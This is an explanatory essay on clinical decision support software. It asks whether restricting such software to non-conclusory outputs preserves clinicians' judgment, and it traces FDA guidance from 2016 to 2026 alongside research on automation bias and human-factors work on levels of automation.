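# Restricting AI to non-conclusory outputs: does it preserve human judgment or launder it?

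## The difference between software that informs and software that decides

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice for preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. It includes both reminders that a patient is due for a vaccination and programs that estimate a patient's chance of dying within a year of a lung transplant. In the United States, a 2016 statute exempted some of this software from medical device regulation if it meets four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reads one of those conditions as denying the exemption to software that directs the clinician. The general idea behind that condition is that software should inform professionals without telling them what to conclude. People disagree about whether such a restriction leaves the judgment with the human or only appears to.

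Mr. Doyle, an invented patient, is 58, weighs 96 kilograms, smokes, and has a blood pressure of 152/94. His blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, came back normal. He has come to see Dr. Lund about his knee. The clinic's software uses this information to estimate his risk of a heart attack or stroke. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) gives a similar program as an example.

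The model starts from −2.9, adds 0.8 for the blood pressure, 0.7 for the smoking and 0.2 for the weight, and subtracts 0.3 for the normal BNP, for a total of −1.5. A standard formula, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts this total, $z$, into a probability of 18% over the next ten years. The numbers are made up, but many real risk calculators have this form. The clinic could show Dr. Lund the result in at least seven ways.

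| Display | What Dr. Lund sees | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The four values, at the top of the record | What they add up to, and whether to act |
| Flag | "Raised cardiovascular risk" | How high the risk is, why, and what to do |
| Evidence for and against | Blood pressure, smoking and weight listed as raising the risk, BNP as lowering it | How much it all amounts to, and what to do |
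| Risk score | "18% over ten years" | Whether 18% is enough to treat, and how |
| Ranked options | Blood-pressure drug (risk falls to 9%), stopping smoking (10%), losing weight (15%) | Which of them to choose, if any |
| Single recommendation | "Start a blood-pressure drug" | Whether to accept it |
| Automatic order | A prescription, already at the pharmacy | Whether to cancel it |

The model is the same in every row. The flag comes from comparing the 18% with a threshold of, say, 10%. The ranked options come from redoing the sum with one item removed. Without the 0.8 for blood pressure, the total is −2.3, which gives 9%. This is crude, since it assumes that treatment removes the whole effect of a risk factor. The single recommendation is the top of the list with the rest hidden, and the automatic order is the same recommendation sent to the pharmacy. Even the raw data may depend on the calculation,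 if the software uses it to pick these four values out of several hundred. Someone who saw only the screen could not tell how much the software had done.

A *non-conclusory output* gives information, evidence, a score or options and leaves open what to conclude or do. The first five displays fit that definition, and the single recommendation and the automatic order do not. The boundary is not sharp, though. "Raised risk" is already a small conclusion, because somebody chose the 10% line by weighing missed heart attacks against needless prescriptions. It is also not obvious which side of the boundary a risk score falls on. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) classed a score for a specific disease with directives, but the 2026 version drops that statement.

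### Automation bias and laundering

The display matters because of *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. The FDA divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where the clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. If a nurse typed another patient's blood pressure into Mr. Doyle's record, Dr. Lund would make an error of commission by prescribing the drug even though the cuff on Mr. Doyle's arm reads 118/76. If both of Mr. Doyle's brothers had heart attacks before fifty, but the software has no field for family history and shows no flag, Dr. Lund would make an error of omission by never asking about it.

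Experiments have produced many errors of both commission and omission. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, highlights a study of commission errors by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The setting was artificial (the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, after ten cases in which they were always right), so the figures show what can happen but do not give a rate for ordinary clinics. To study omission errors, Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave prescribers decision support that sometimes failed to raise a needed alert. When it failed, these participants missed 28.7% more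 prescribing errors than a control group with no decision support.

If a clinician defers in this way and then signs, the record is inaccurate. *Laundering of judgment* means presenting a decision that software in effect made as the independent judgment of the human who signed it. Suppose Dr. Lund, with thirty patients to see, approves whatever is at the top of the ranked list. Mr. Doyle's record will show a clinical decision by Dr. Lund, but not the ranking.

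Laundering of judgment is related to a better-known idea, agency laundering, but mostly works in the opposite direction. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) describe people who hide behind a process. In their example, a department chair who wants to abolish a subject appoints a committee that she knows will abolish it, then tells her angry colleagues that the committee decided. The process gives cover to a person, whereas in laundering of judgment a person's signature gives cover to a process. The two can overlap, because Rubel and colleagues' definition allows the cover to be a "process, person, or entity". A hospital or vendor that owes an account of its software's output, and lets the doctor's signature delay that account, is therefore laundering its own agency through her.

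*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser term. Its title word, formed by analogy with greenwashing, refers to using phrases such as "human in the loop" mainly to put a system in the best light. Humanwashing is a fault in how people describe a system, whereas laundering, as defined above, is a false statement about who made a particular decision, which one can in principle check.

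### How to tell whether judgment survived

How often a doctor's decision matches the software's output does not, on its own, show whether the doctor relies on the software. If the program is good, a doctor who copies its output will agree with it nearly all the time, but so will a good doctor who works out every case alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states the rule that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the human's first answer already matched the software's advice.

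So the researcher needs the answer the doctor gave before seeing the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-step design borrowed from older research on how people take advice. The participant answers, sees the software's answer, and answers again. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used some version of this design.

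In an invented example, Dr. Lund and a colleague, Dr. Marsh, each decide whether to treat the same 100 patients. To keep the arithmetic simple, the two doctors give identical first answers and differ only in what they do after seeing the software's answers.

| Doctor's first answer | Software's answer | Cases | Dr. Lund switches | Dr. Marsh switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 0 | 0 |
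| Right | Wrong | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The *harmful switch rate* is how often a person who was right changes to the software's wrong answer. Ten cases gave the doctors the chance. Dr. Lund switched in two of them, a rate of 20%, and Dr. Marsh in nine, a rate of 90%. The *helpful switch rate* is how often a person who was wrong changes to the software's right answer. There were twenty such cases, and the rates are 10/20, or 50%, for Dr. Lund and 3/20, or 15%, for Dr. Marsh. (Schemmer and colleagues call the helpful rate "relative AI reliance". Their "relative self-reliance" is one minus the harmful rate.)

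Cruder counts don't show these differences. Both doctors end up agreeing with the software in 82 cases and change their minds in 12, but Dr. Lund finishes with 78 right answers and Dr. Marsh with 64. Raees and Papangelis found eight studies that reported an agreement count and eight that reported an undivided switch count, and they point out that neither measures whether the reliance was appropriate.

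*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies monitor how often officials override an AI recommendation, and treat an official who never does so as evidence that no meaningful oversight exists. This proposal has the same problem. Dr. Lund and Dr. Marsh both depart from the software 18 times in 100, so their override rates don't distinguish them. And if a program is very accurate, a careful official might have almost nothing to override. The paper also suggests looking for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could read them. That looks sounder, because those officials are plainly not checking the recommendations.

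Both rates matter. A doctor who never looks at the screen has a harmful and a helpful switch rate of zero, so her judgment is fully preserved but the software is pointless. The goal is a low harmful rate and a high helpful one, which people achieve only in part. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer to fake news headlines. People who were right kept their answer against wrong advice 80% of the time, a harmful switch rate of about 20%. People who were wrong took the right advice only 34% of the time. On those numbers, rejecting right advice is at least as much of a problem as accepting wrong advice.

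That seems to conflict with the results for radiologists, whose accuracy fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong. The tasks were different, which may explain the conflict. Writing down an answer first may also make people stick to it, in which case the two-step design measures deference under conditions that already discourage it. Most of the evidence also comes from non-experts, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants or crowd workers.

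Switch rates are also harder to use with non-conclusory outputs, because the software has to give an answer for the person to switch to. "Start a blood-pressure drug" is an answer. "18% over ten years" becomes one only after somebody picks a threshold, and four raw values never do. For such displays, researchers can still compare people's accuracy before and after they see the output, or compare people who see it with people who don't. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, made the before-and-after comparison. Participants looked at an image, then at a heatmap that marked regions of it, and then at the software's yes-or-no diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The heatmap named no conclusion, but it still led some participants to abandon right answers. In general, their accuracy fell after the heatmap and rose again after the diagnosis.

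### Two questions that the debate runs together

Asking whether a restriction preserves judgment or launders it means asking both whether the human's decision is really their own and whether the person held responsible had a real chance to decide otherwise.

A doctor can exercise judgment without having a real chance to act on it, or have that chance and not use it. If Dr. Lund has a free afternoon, the full record and a department that never questions her, but accepts the recommendation out of habit, the decision is hardly her own. It still seems fair to hold her to it, because she had every chance to decide differently. Suppose instead that she has seven minutes. She knows that Mr. Doyle gets dizzy when he stands up, and she thinks the drug is a mistake, but declining it requires a written justification and a review by her department head, so she signs against her own judgment.

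*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a realistic case. An endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to unnecessary care. An endocrinologist who overrides it has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and the patient is harmed if the tool turns out to be right. Although the tool has not recommended anything, its flag has made it much harder for the endocrinologist to act on the original judgment.

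The switch rates help answer only part of the first question. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can redistribute a person's attention and confidence while that person stays formally responsible, and this may happen before there is any first answer to record. Answering the second question requires knowing how many minutes the doctor had, what she could look up, and what happens to colleagues who override the software. In KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), a former independent medical examiner writes that a real review requires a framework, the records, time to compare them, and the authority to reach one's own decision. The philosophers Bharosa and van den Hoven give a similar list of conditions for holding someone responsible (moral agency, freedom, control and knowledge) and warn that algorithmic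 decision-making can undermine them.

Removing the recommendation from Dr. Lund's screen might well change her answer to the first question. It does little for the second because it gives her no more time, and it may make matters worse by letting her signature look more independent than it was.

Defenders of the restriction argue that clinicians who have to draw the conclusion themselves keep thinking and catch more of the software's errors. Critics who suspect laundering respond that a flag or a score can influence a hurried clinician as much as a recommendation, so the rule mainly changes who is named as the decision-maker. Others think the line should depend on how accurate the software is and whether the clinician can check it. They argue that a rule against stating conclusions can keep a correct one from the person who needs it.

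## How the FDA has drawn the line, from 2016 to 2026

The 2016 statute that exempted some CDS from device regulation was the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December. It added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the main US statute on food, drugs and devices. Under that provision, CDS is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria, put here in plainer words than the statute's:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or a sensor.
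2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, because the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

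The FDA calls software that meets all four criteria *Non-Device CDS*. Criteria 1 and 2 mostly concern what goes into the software. Mr. Doyle's blood pressure, taken once with a cuff, is medical information. A stream of readings from a wearable monitor is a pattern, and software that analyzes a pattern or a scan is a device, however limited its output. Software producing the mammography suggestions that misled radiologists would therefore be a device, as would the tool that flagged a thyroid nodule on ultrasound, even if they only drew a circle on the image. The dispute about conclusions matters most for software that works from records, and it concerns Criteria 3 and 4.

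The wording of Criterion 3 does not distinguish one recommendation from a list of them or bar software from stating a conclusion. The FDA added that interpretation later. The statute's criteria also depend on what the software is "intended for", so a maker that designs a screen to let Dr. Lund check the calculation may satisfy Criterion 4 even if she never checks it. The legal test does not include how much clinicians actually rely on a product, although the FDA suggests that some developers may need to try their designs out on users.

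The exemption has other limits. It covers software for health care professionals, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and clinical social workers, but not software for patients. If the clinic sent the same calculation to Mr. Doyle's phone, the exemption would not apply. Software that meets the legal test for the highest-risk class of device also remains a device. And the Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring an exempt function back under regulation, after notice and a comment period, if the Secretary finds it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

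### What device status asks of a maker

A company whose software counts as a medical device must register with the FDA, run a quality management system, and report deaths and serious injuries linked to the product. How much the FDA reviews before sale depends on the device's risk class. Most Class I (low-risk) devices need no review. Most Class II (moderate-risk) devices need a 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A low- or moderate-risk product with no such equivalent can use the De Novo route. Class III (high-risk) devices need premarket approval, usually supported by clinical trials. Later software changes can require another submission unless the FDA has already accepted a plan for them.

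None of this forbids software from stating a conclusion. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, points to a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared through a 510(k) in December 2025. The product uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol underneath, and a clinician supervises. Criterion 3 is therefore a condition for an exemption. A maker can let its software recommend starting a blood-pressure drug and go through the FDA, or leave out the recommendation and skip the FDA. In the second case, nobody at the agency checks whether the software works well before it is sold.

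### The drafts and the 2022 guidance

The FDA took almost six years to settle on a reading. Its first draft, in December 2017, focused on Criterion 4, under which a clinician should be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software. The second, in September 2019, borrowed two scales from an international forum of device regulators, one for how much the software's output contributes to the decision and one for how serious the patient's condition is. That draft also proposed *enforcement discretion* for some low-risk software whose basis a clinician could not review. Such software would legally remain a device, but the FDA would not enforce the device requirements against it. The final guidance dropped that proposal and kept only a reference to the forum's document.

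In that final guidance, issued on 28 September 2022, the FDA read Criterion 3 narrowly. Software may "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision, but it may not replace or direct the clinician's judgment. The FDA distinguished the two by the level of automation and the urgency of the decision.

The FDA based its reasoning on automation bias. It held that people are more likely to over-rely on software that gives "a single, specific, selected output" than on software that gives a list of options, because they accept the one answer without weighing the other information they have. For evidence, it cited one conference paper from 2004. It also held that urgency makes this worse, since the clinician has no time to consider anything else. The FDA concluded that software fails Criterion 3 if it gives a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output, or if it supports a time-critical decision.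 Software that gives a list of options can pass, even if the list is ranked. Software that named one chemotherapy drug for a patient was a device, whereas software that listed the approved drugs for the patient's type of cancer could be exempt. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, failed because its output was specific and the decision it supported was time-critical.

The FDA also failed software that reports that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease, or that gives a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease. This is the strictest part of the 2022 text and the hardest to derive from the argument about lists. A risk of "18% over ten years" is a single output, and Dr. Lund might well accept it unchecked. But the software could not have shown her a list of alternatives instead, and the number leaves the treatment decision entirely to her.

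The FDA's own examples did not strictly follow the rule either. One example that passed was an alert that tells a doctor a test order is redundant and advises discontinuing it, which is a single instruction. In another, the software identifies the class of over-the-counter allergy drug likely to work best for the patient and lists the drugs in that class. The software has therefore made the main choice before the clinician sees the list. Both examples remain in the 2026 text.

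Criterion 4, on independent review, came with a set of disclosures. For Mr. Doyle's calculator, the screen or the accompanying documents would have to tell Dr. Lund:

- what the calculator is for, who should use it and for which patients;
- which measurements it needs, how to take them and how good they have to be;
- how it works in plain language, what data its makers built it on, and how it performed in validation studies, including any groups of patients in whom it did badly or went untested;
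- anything unusual about this patient's inputs, such as a missing BNP result.

The FDA asked for this background even when the software was complex or proprietary. In two of its examples, the background determines whether a program is a device. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and return a ranked list of approved treatments, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer program qualifies as Non-Device CDS because it gives the clinician the full study reports, marks the studies that best match the patient and explains the ranking. The depression program is a device because it provides a similar list without the full reports or the matching studies. A third program, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, does not qualify either. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases, but the clinician cannot see which variables drove the suggestion.

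This information helps only if the clinician reads it. In its examples of software that meets Criterion 4, the FDA simply expects the user to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or assess the studies. Dr. Lund has the training but, with seven minutes for Mr. Doyle, probably not the time.

### January 2026

Opponents of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to a client note from the law firm Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the document. Its commissioner, Makary, announced the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency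 had not asked for public comment, which they call unusual for changes that were more than minor. Another law firm, Cooley, however, describes the updates as incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

Both descriptions are defensible, because the FDA kept most of the rule and removed the reasoning behind it. It dropped the argument that a single output invites more automation bias than a list, along with the statement that risk scores fail. It kept the definition of automation bias, with the 2004 paper in its footnote, but moved it from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. In 2022 the FDA treated automation bias as a reason to limit what software may conclude, whereas it now treats it as a reason to ensure that the clinician has the time and the means to check. The FDA still lists the "level of software automation" as a consideration under Criterion 4, but no longer explains what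 difference it makes.

Criterion 3 still excludes software that gives a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output, but the FDA now intends to use enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. A program that names the only appropriate antibiotic is therefore still legally a device, but its maker can sell it as if it were not. This is less secure than an exemption because FDA guidance does not bind the agency, and the FDA can withdraw the policy by issuing another document, as it had just done with the 2022 guidance.

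The FDA does not define "only one option is clinically appropriate", and it applies the phrase loosely in its examples. One program sorts patients with chronic low back pain into a single recommended pathway, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon. Another recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. In both fields, doctors often have more than one reasonable choice. A third program usually shows several possible diagnoses but may show just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The software itself determines which alternatives are improbable, and the clinician does not see the ones it left out and cannot tell from the screen if it was wrong to omit them.

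Three of the seven examples add the condition that a clinician should review, revise and finalize the output. The FDA does not explain whether a doctor who signs the draft unchanged after ten seconds meets that condition.

The wording of an output can also decide its legal status. In 2022, the FDA classed software that identified one chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and biopsy as a device. It has since dropped that example. Its examples of Non-Device CDS now include software that uses the same information to tell the clinician that the patient falls within the population for which a particular chemotherapy drug is approved. This software needs no enforcement discretion if it follows the drug's official labeling and meets Criterion 4. The labeling gives the clinician something firm to check the output against, but a busy oncologist could take "this patient is in the approved population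 for drug X" to mean much the same as "drug X."

The FDA removed one other program from its list of device examples. That program uses prescriptions, family history and location to identify patients with a possible opioid addiction. The FDA did not move it to the exempt list, so its status is now unclear.

The FDA put more weight on Criterion 4 but also relaxed it somewhat. The software's documents can now describe the general approach in as much detail as suits the user, and the FDA says only that they "could" include the underlying logic. It wants makers to avoid information overload and put the most decision-relevant information first. It still asks for a description of the data and the validation results. The change may well help, because clinicians are more likely to read a short explanation than a long one, but it also leaves a determined reader with less information.

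On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance with a minor correction. According to the revision note, the FDA deleted references to time-critical decision-making on two pages to match the 6 January update. The deleted words evidently concerned Criterion 3, because the 2022 version listed urgency among that criterion's conditions and the reissued version does not. The correction probably changed no product's status, because software for urgent decisions still fails Criterion 4 on the ground that the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA left a similar reference in the list of examples, where a sepsis alarm still fails "Criterion 3 or 4" partly because it supports a time-critical decision.

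### The August 2026 discussion paper

Seven months later the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated 18 August 2026. It covers devices built on generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content in response to open-ended requests. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose policy changes. The paper also leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it discusses. It is nonbinding and contains 26 questions for the public, but it shows how the FDA might draw the line if it started again.

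The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis measures how directive or autonomous the function is. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's note, gives its four positions:

- informational and non-directive, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event;
- informational but action-directing, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care;
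- action-taking under a clinician's supervision;
- action-taking and fully autonomous.

Assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders all count as taking action. The other axis measures the harm from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics reports that advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash sits low on the grid, while advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department sits high, though both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke patient.

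Under the statute, software either meets Criterion 3 or fails it, whereas the grid has degrees and gives the harm from an error as much weight as the form of the output. The grid closely resembles the pair of scales that the FDA used in its 2019 draft and then dropped. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares it to the international standard for risk management of medical devices, which considers how probable and how severe a harm is. On her reading, the more autonomous the software, the less oversight there is and the more likely a wrong output is to do harm. That assumes that clinicians who receive only information will catch some of the errors in it, and the dispute is over how many they catch.

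The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum and would judge it by an output's substance. According to Innolitics, a line such as "talk to your doctor" does not make an output any less directive. Nor would opening with information make a chatbot less directive if it then drifts into advice. Crowell therefore warns companies that regulators may class a product as action-directing even if its label calls it purely informational. For Mr. Doyle, "Start a blood-pressure drug" would still be a directive with "for information only" printed beneath it. By the same logic, an 18% in red type beside a pre-filled prescription that needs one click ought to count as more directive than an 18% in a table of results. Neither of the earlier texts gave the FDA much basis for judging such design choices, so this is the part of the paper that most directly answers the worry about laundering.

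The clinician's ability to check a result, which the statute covers in Criterion 4, affects a function's place on the paper's consequences axis. The FDA is considering placing laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing higher on that axis, even when they don't direct anyone to act, because users often cannot verify the basis for the result. Functions for patients may also be placed higher for a similar reason.

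A product's position on the grid would also determine how much evidence its maker must produce. In its press release, the FDA compares the proposed testing to the way physicians are trained and evaluated, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. One of the ten proposed groups of benchmarks covers communication, and Innolitics lists automation bias among the things that group would test for. The FDA is proposing to look for automation bias in the product, whereas in 2022 it inferred the bias from the form of the output. The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

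The FDA's discussion paper is little help to a maker deciding whether to go to the agency at all. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper does not settle which functions are devices or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA not to extend the term "device" to software outside the statutory definition. If the grid applies only to devices, the four criteria still determine which software it covers.

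Comments closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals, counts more than 500 of them, offering varied advice. The FDA does not appear to have issued anything further on generative AI or CDS since. Its guidance of 20 October, announced in a press release (FDA, 2026), concerns apps that drug companies offer alongside their prescription medicines. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In November, Reuter (2026) wrote in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA still planned to develop a policy. That may take a while, since Covington recalls that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the key guidance followed years later. The January 2026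 text remains the FDA's reading of the four criteria until something replaces it.

### Mr. Doyle's results under the three texts

The table applies each text to the seven displays, with an extra row for a prediction over 24 hours. It assumes the maker has made all the disclosures for Criterion 4. The last column also assumes generative AI produced the display, since the August paper would not apply to a fixed formula like the one in Dr. Lund's clinic. Entries with "probably" in them are inferences from the FDA's examples, because the FDA has not addressed those cases.

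| Display | September 2022 | January 2026 | August 2026 (place on the activity axis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Not a device | Not a device | Non-directive |
| Flag: "Raised cardiovascular risk" | Probably a device | Probably enforcement discretion | Probably non-directive |
| Evidence for and against | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Probably non-directive |
| Risk score: "18% over ten years" | Device | Enforcement discretion | Non-directive |
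| Ranked options | Not a device, but probably a device if it shows the percentages | Not a device | Probably non-directive, or more directive if the top option stands out |
| Single recommendation | Device | Device; enforcement discretion only if no other option is clinically appropriate | Action-directing |
| Automatic order | Device | Device | Action-taking; supervised if Dr. Lund has to approve it first |
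| Risk score for the next 24 hours | Device | Device, without enforcement discretion | Probably non-directive, with severe consequences |

Oddly, in the 2022 column, showing Dr. Lund the 18% made the software a device, but ranking three treatments by how far each would lower that 18% did not, as long as the percentages were hidden. A maker could therefore avoid regulation by hiding the number and showing the conclusion drawn from it. Dr. Lund would then see that the drug ranked first but not that stopping smoking was nearly as good (10% against 9%), the fact she would most need in order to disagree.

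In January 2026 the FDA used a nearly identical risk score, with the same four inputs, as its first example of enforcement discretion. The example does not fit its heading, because a probability is not a recommendation, let alone the only clinically appropriate one. The FDA may still consider a score a specific output that fails Criterion 3, but have decided to tolerate it. Or it may no longer hold that view and have put the example under that heading for convenience. The August paper makes the second explanation more likely, because it uses the same kind of score to illustrate the least directive position on the axis, but a maker who wanted certainty would have to ask the agency.

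Whether the single recommendation qualifies for enforcement discretion depends on how one reads the undefined phrase. The clinic's software found three options for Mr. Doyle, so on a literal reading "Start a blood-pressure drug" does not qualify. A maker could reply that the back-pain program also picks one pathway out of several, and the FDA's text would not clearly prove the maker wrong.

The FDA contrasts its cardiovascular example with two versions of the program that would remain devices under active oversight. One also uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation. The other keeps the four ordinary inputs but predicts an event within the next 24 hours. In the 24-hour version, Dr. Lund's screen could look identical apart from two words, and she would get no more instruction about what to do than she gets from the ten-year score. She has time to look into a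 ten-year risk at the next appointment, ask a colleague, or repeat the blood test, but an 18% chance of a heart attack by tomorrow means sending Mr. Doyle to hospital now or taking responsibility for not doing so.

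## The case that stopping short of a conclusion preserves judgment

In 2022 the FDA argued that people defer more to a single answer than to a list, an idea it borrowed from research on pilots and control-room operators. Researchers in that field, called human factors, had spent decades studying how much of a task to give to a machine that sometimes fails. Many concluded that a machine can do most of the looking and calculating fairly safely, but that serious problems begin when it also chooses the action. Their work is the best support for restricting software to non-conclusory outputs, although it draws the line in a different place than the FDA does.

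### From analysis to choice

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can set the level of automation separately at each stage. For instance, a hospital could fully automate diagnosis and leave treatment entirely to the doctor.

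On Dr. Lund's screen, the raw data belong to the acquisition stage. The flag, the evidence for and against, and the 18% belong to analysis, because they describe Mr. Doyle without naming an action. The automatic order carries out a decision. The ranked options and the single recommendation belong to selection, and differ only in how far they narrow the choice. Slides from NASA illustrate this with a collision-avoidance aid for aircraft, in which "climb or turn left" is a lower level of decision aid than "climb climb!!" Analysis has levels too, since the aid can display all the nearby aircraft or only the one most likely to be a threat.

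The usual explanation is that the step from analysis to selection matters so much because choosing forces people to pay attention. Psychologists have long known that people remember material better when they produce it than when they read it. If Dr. Lund has to choose a treatment, she has to think about Mr. Doyle's blood pressure, his smoking and his dizzy spells, and she will probably still have them in mind when he phones on Friday feeling faint. If she only has to accept the software's choice of drug, she can skip most of that thinking, and she won't notice what she skipped until the software makes a mistake. Human-factors researchers call what she loses *situation awareness*, a grasp of what state the system is in and where it is heading.

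### Pilots in icing conditions

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested this step in a flight simulator. They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no decision aid, another had a status display that showed where ice was forming, and the third had a command display that recommended what to do about it. Ice can form on the wings or on the tailplane, and the right response to one can make the other worse. A pilot whose wings are stalling lowers the nose and adds power, whereas a pilot whose tailplane is stalling pulls back on the controls and retracts the flaps.

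Each pilot flew 20 approaches, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The aid was right 70% of the time. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports stall rates, averaged over the two displays, of 30% with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Taken at face value, those averages mean an aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match having no aid (0.83 × 18 + 0.17 × 89 ≈ 30). At 70%, the same sum gives a stall rate of 39%.

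With both displays, pilots given wrong information performed worse than unaided pilots, especially with the command display or in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that, unless a decision aid is perfectly reliable, status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields, including medicine.

This experiment supports the defenders of the restriction about as strongly as a single small experiment can. The participants were professionals, the task was realistic and the software was often wrong. But the status display was itself a conclusion. "Ice on the tailplane" is a diagnosis, and its medical counterpart, a message that a patient may have a particular disease, failed Criterion 3 in 2022. The experiment favours naming the problem over naming the action. It did not test whether the pilots would have done even better without the diagnosis.

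Bragg and colleagues suggest that a command display may be better when a pilot has to react immediately, as in a stall, even if the command is sometimes wrong. They prefer a status display when a wrong action would have very serious consequences or when there is more time. The FDA, by contrast, treated urgency as a reason to deny software the exemption. The two positions are compatible, since a command may be useful in an emergency and still need testing before anyone sells it. But the case for withholding the conclusion is clearly stronger for a slow decision like Mr. Doyle's than for a stroke or a cardiac arrest.

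### What happens when the automation fails

Human-factors researchers call the general pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance while the system works but leaves people worse off when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, base the claim on a 2014 meta-analysis, by some of the same researchers, of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree means a later stage, a higher level within a stage, or both.

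Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. A tau of 1 means every step up in automation went with a higher rank on the measure, and −1 means every step up went with a lower rank.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
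| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as the operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The most relevant result comes from six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected or carried out an action. In these experiments, the correlation with normal performance rose to +0.68, and that with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The team concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once the machine helps choose the action or chooses it alone, and recommended keeping operators involved in that choice wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern.

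The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown (their taus were −0.82 and −1), and both came from members of the meta-analysis team. The team also identified the boundary afterwards, while looking for factors that might explain the differences between experiments. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

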